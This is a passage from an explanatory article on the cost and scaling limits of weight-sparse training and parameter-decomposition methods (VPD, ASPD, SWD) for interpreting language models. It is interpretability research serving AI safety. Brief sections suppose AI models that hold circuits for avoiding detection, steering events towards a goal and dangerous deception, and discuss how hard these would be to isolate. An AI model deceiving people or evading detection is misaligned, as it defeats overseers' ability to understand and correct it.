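| Weight-sparse training | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Not applicable |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-3-8B |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-3-8B |
| Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5 (up to 3B), Qwen3.5-27B |

Weight-sparse training is inefficient on hardware that runs dense models well. Decomposition works on dense models as they are, but it's unclear how the compute it needs and the number of pieces it produces grow with model size.

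### Why scattered zeros are slow

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable dense models. Much of this difference is due to how GPUs multiply matrices. Most of a GPU's speed comes from its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

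Tensor cores need data in regular, contiguous blocks of up to 128 × 256 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights can be anywhere, a block of that size has about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries. Multiplying it takes as long as multiplying a block with no zeros, so almost all the work is multiplication by zero.

The GPU's ordinary cores (CUDA cores) can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower than its tensor cores. Based on that ratio alone, they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1%, probably because fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow.

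Some tensor cores can also use a more regular kind of sparsity, in which every group of four weights has at least two zeros. This at most doubles the speed, and the gain in practice has usually been smaller. It helps little when only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, because the chip still processes half of the matrix's entries.

Special hardware would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never close the gap. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a chip for dense matrices can use for more arithmetic units.

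### Why training is harder to speed up than running

Training a weight matrix takes three multiplications per step. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the gradient back to the layer's input, and the third computes the gradient of the weights. Sparse weights reduce the compute needed for the first two. The third multiplies activations by gradients, both of which Gao and colleagues treat as dense, so it takes as much compute as before. In a dense model the three take about the same amount of compute, so even eliminating the first two would make training at most three times faster.

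Most of that third result is discarded, since training keeps only the largest weights after each update. But the training procedure has to compute the update to know which weights are largest. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this selection or spreading it over many steps.

The gradual reduction in nonzero weights adds to the training compute. If the fraction of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even hardware that skipped every zero weight would do about a quarter of the multiplications needed to train a dense model of the same width. Reducing the fraction faster could avoid much of this extra compute.

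The optimiser also uses memory to store moments for every weight, including the zeros. Optimisers that store less could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues have not shown that they work as well for training sparse models. Choosing the largest weights and activations takes significant time, because the standard routine sorts them. Searching for a cutoff value instead was much faster.

Gao and colleagues left most of these improvements out of their training runs because including them would have made the code harder to change. They think the remaining engineering problems can be solved, so the factor of 100 to 1,000 could fall. But they don't expect it to disappear, and they conclude that the method can neither produce interpretable frontier models nor fully explain existing ones.

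### Larger models and larger circuits

More efficient training would not solve the other problem, which is that Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A weight-sparse model that matched it with a tenth as many nonzero weights would still need 17.5 billion, several hundred times the current limit.

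More capable models may also have circuits that are too large to read. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. Those presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels of the string-closing circuit. Gao and colleagues concede that circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, because each node is so small. Researchers might then need AI systems to interpret them. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a worse possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

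### Two substitutes for a sparse frontier model

The first substitute is a series of interpretable models, up to about GPT-3's capability, that researchers could study instead of frontier models. Gao and colleagues say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, which they think could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

Learning about a frontier model from a smaller, sparse one depends on whether dense and sparse models of different sizes share the same kinds of circuit. There is some evidence for this at small scale, since sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly and fail on the same long lists. But a frontier model can do things that GPT-3 can't, and the circuits behind those abilities may have no counterpart in a smaller model. Studying the smaller model would at best suggest what to look for in the frontier model.

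The second substitute is a sparse model bridged to a frontier model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text involving deception. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a model could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Training a sparse model to match a frontier model on a narrow task would save compute only if the task needs a small part of the frontier model. Closing a string probably does, but deceiving someone convincingly may take planning, knowledge of the subject and a good idea of what the other person believes, all of which the sparse model would have to reproduce. Training on a narrow set of texts also gives the sparse model more ways to match the frontier model's outputs without working in the same way. A safety case has to cover situations in which nobody expected deception, and the training texts could easily leave these out.

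### How far decomposition has scaled

When Bushnaq and colleagues released VPD, they wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models people care about. The largest model they fully decomposed was the 67-million-parameter one. In the paper, they are more cautious. They call this "still a small model" and expect the method to need further improvement as unforeseen problems appear at larger scales.

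Cao and colleagues have since decomposed a larger model with ASPD. They split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, about 85 million weights, into 442,368 components. Like VPD's subcomponents, these have rank one, but ASPD decides which ones to use with a sparse autoencoder that it trains at the same time. For a matrix with input $x$, the approximate output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c s_c\, u_c\,(v_c^\top x)$$

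where $s_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ of the autoencoder is active and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat{y}$ match the matrix's actual output and makes the features reconstruct the residual stream. An average of 32 components per matrix are active at each position.

Cao and colleagues' method is much easier to scale than VPD, because each matrix's decomposition is trained on that matrix's own output and there is no adversary. Decomposing all of GPT-2 took 2 billion tokens on four GPUs. But the method leaves out VPD's two main protections against false decompositions. It doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, or the model's output to be preserved when unused components are removed in different combinations. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their measures of interpretability and editing.

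ASPD's components seem to correspond to something in the original weights. In one attention head of GPT-2, removing a query component and a key component strongly suppressed an attention pattern that earlier research had identified. This is good evidence for that pair, but the experiment didn't test the other 442,366 components. ASPD is evidence that a looser kind of decomposition can scale further, but it doesn't show whether VPD can.

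Results from single matrices in larger models are less encouraging for VPD. On the Qwen-3-8B matrix where VPD's intruder score was close to chance, ASPD scored 57%. Cao and colleagues also tried to change a chosen feature, with little effect on others, by removing components. On Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random components, while VPD's were slightly less well targeted than random removal.

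However, Cao and colleagues gave VPD the same learning rate and loss weights on all three models they tested, although these settings usually need the most tuning. A variant that adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically did not change their conclusions, but it left the other settings as they were. The scores therefore show that VPD does not work on larger models without careful tuning, but they are weaker evidence of how well it could work with such tuning.

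### What the 27B result establishes

The largest model in any of these tests is Qwen3.5-27B, in which Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix. They showed that SWD can work on a matrix from a model of that size using little data, and that researchers can build small circuits from the resulting units.

Nobody has tested whether the errors would stay manageable if every matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters were replaced, as was done in GPT-2 small, so the result does not show that the method can explain a model of that size. Yan and colleagues say that verifying the method at scale "remains open" and warn that their tests are not guaranteed to cover rare, safety-relevant cases. The result is also not evidence that VPD would scale, because SWD does not use VPD's causal importances or adversary.

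### What grows with the size of the model

VPD's costs come from several sources, and some of them should be easier to control than others.

Each training step runs the model five times: once in its original form to get its predictions, once with random masks and three times with adversarial masks. The four masked runs also need a backward pass. The number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of matrices. It did in SPD, so a model with 100 layers and six matrices per layer would have needed 600 extra runs.

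Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models, especially deeper ones, may need more than three adversarial steps, though nobody knows how many. The adversary stores 1.3 billion values, and this number would also grow with the number of subcomponents.

The causal importance network has eight times as many parameters as the original model and was trained on a quarter as many tokens, so training it took roughly twice as much compute as training the original, not counting the masked runs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a larger model will probably need a larger importance network. If the proportions stayed the same, decomposing a frontier model would take more compute than training it did.

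A new model usually needs new settings, and each attempt to find them can take a full training run. This is affordable for a small model, but even a few failed attempts would be very expensive at frontier scale.

Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents. They gave the model up to 30 passages of up to 41 tokens for each subcomponent, along with statistics about the tokens where it was active. Labelling is easy to run in parallel, but the total work grows with the number of subcomponents.

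### Ten thousand pieces or 360 million

VPD found about 10,000 living subcomponents in 28 million weights, of which 205 were needed at an average position. If both numbers grew in proportion to the weights, a model with a trillion weights would have about 360 million living subcomponents, with about 7.3 million needed at an average position.

At that size, several parts of the current method would become impractical:

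- The adversary would have to store about 12 trillion numbers for a batch of the same size, 12 times as many as the model has weights.
- The importance network has to produce one number for every subcomponent. Even at its current width of 2,048, its last layer alone would need about 740 billion weights.
- The example passages for labelling would come to as many as 440 billion tokens. A person reading the labels at 250 words a minute would need about 190,000 hours.

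These figures assume that the number of subcomponents grows in proportion to the number of weights, which nobody has shown. The large difference between layers 0 and 1 of the small model suggests that the count depends on what a layer does as well as on its size. The count could grow more slowly than the model if larger models reuse the same mechanisms more, or faster if they perform more computations with each matrix. ASPD's 442,368 components aren't evidence either way, because Cao and colleagues chose that number in advance.

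Decomposing several models of different sizes in the same way would show how the count grows with model size. Until someone does this, the figure of 360 million only illustrates what linear growth would produce.

Even a much lower number would be too many for people to study one by one. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to automate more of the analysis, and they suggest decomposing a model on only part of its training text to save compute. This resembles Gao and colleagues' idea of a narrow bridged model and has a similar weakness. False pieces fit more easily when there is less text, as in the GPT-2 decomposition based on two sentences about sport.

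### Circuits that are active almost everywhere

The commenter who worried about circuits that are active on almost every token gave the examples of circuits for avoiding detection and for steering events towards a goal. These might be active on about 1 in 10,000 tokens of ordinary training text, but far more often after further training if they caused dangerous deception.

The difficulty is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits, and the model needs both at every position. Their sum can be written in more than one way:

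$$U_1V_1^\top + U_2V_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_1+U_2)(V_1+V_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(U_1-U_2)(V_1-V_2)^\top$$

The left side keeps the circuits separate, while each piece on the right side mixes them. Both versions have two rank-one pieces that are needed everywhere, so VPD's penalties on importance are the same for both and don't favor the correct one.

Suppose each circuit is idle at 10% of positions, and never at the same time as the other. With the correct pieces, the model needs an average of 1.8 pieces per position. With the mixed pieces, it needs both at every position, because each contains part of whichever circuit is active. The correct pieces therefore have a 10% lower importance loss. If each circuit is idle at only 0.1% of positions, the advantage falls to 0.1%, which training could easily miss.

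Bushnaq replied to the commenter that separating the circuits should lower the training loss if they are idle at least some of the time, so the remaining problem is getting the optimisation to work well enough. Bushnaq did not know whether the current method could separate two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens.

A decomposition trained on ordinary web text would have few examples of a circuit that becomes common only after later training, so researchers would also need text on which the final model uses that circuit. Weight-sparse training has less trouble with constant activity because it limits the number of connections in the model, which are the same for every token.

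### Cheaper alternatives

Researchers may be able to interpret a frontier model without training a sparse model or a decomposition. According to a claim from January 2026, the circuits of ordinary language models are already sparse in the neuron basis, meaning that a small number of existing neurons can account for a behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a similar argument from the research organisation Transluce. If this holds widely, researchers could study the frontier model's own neurons. But a small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret, and it has to pass the same faithfulness tests as any other circuit.

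Another option is to change the architecture. A proposal from June 2026 uses sparsely gated linear neurons, each of which computes a linear function of its input but is active only some of the time. It reports lower (better) perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, at equal compute. This would remove the main economic objection to weight-sparse models, because developers wouldn't have to give up capability to get a more readable model. But perplexity doesn't measure how readable a model is, and a new architecture doesn't help interpret models that companies have already trained.
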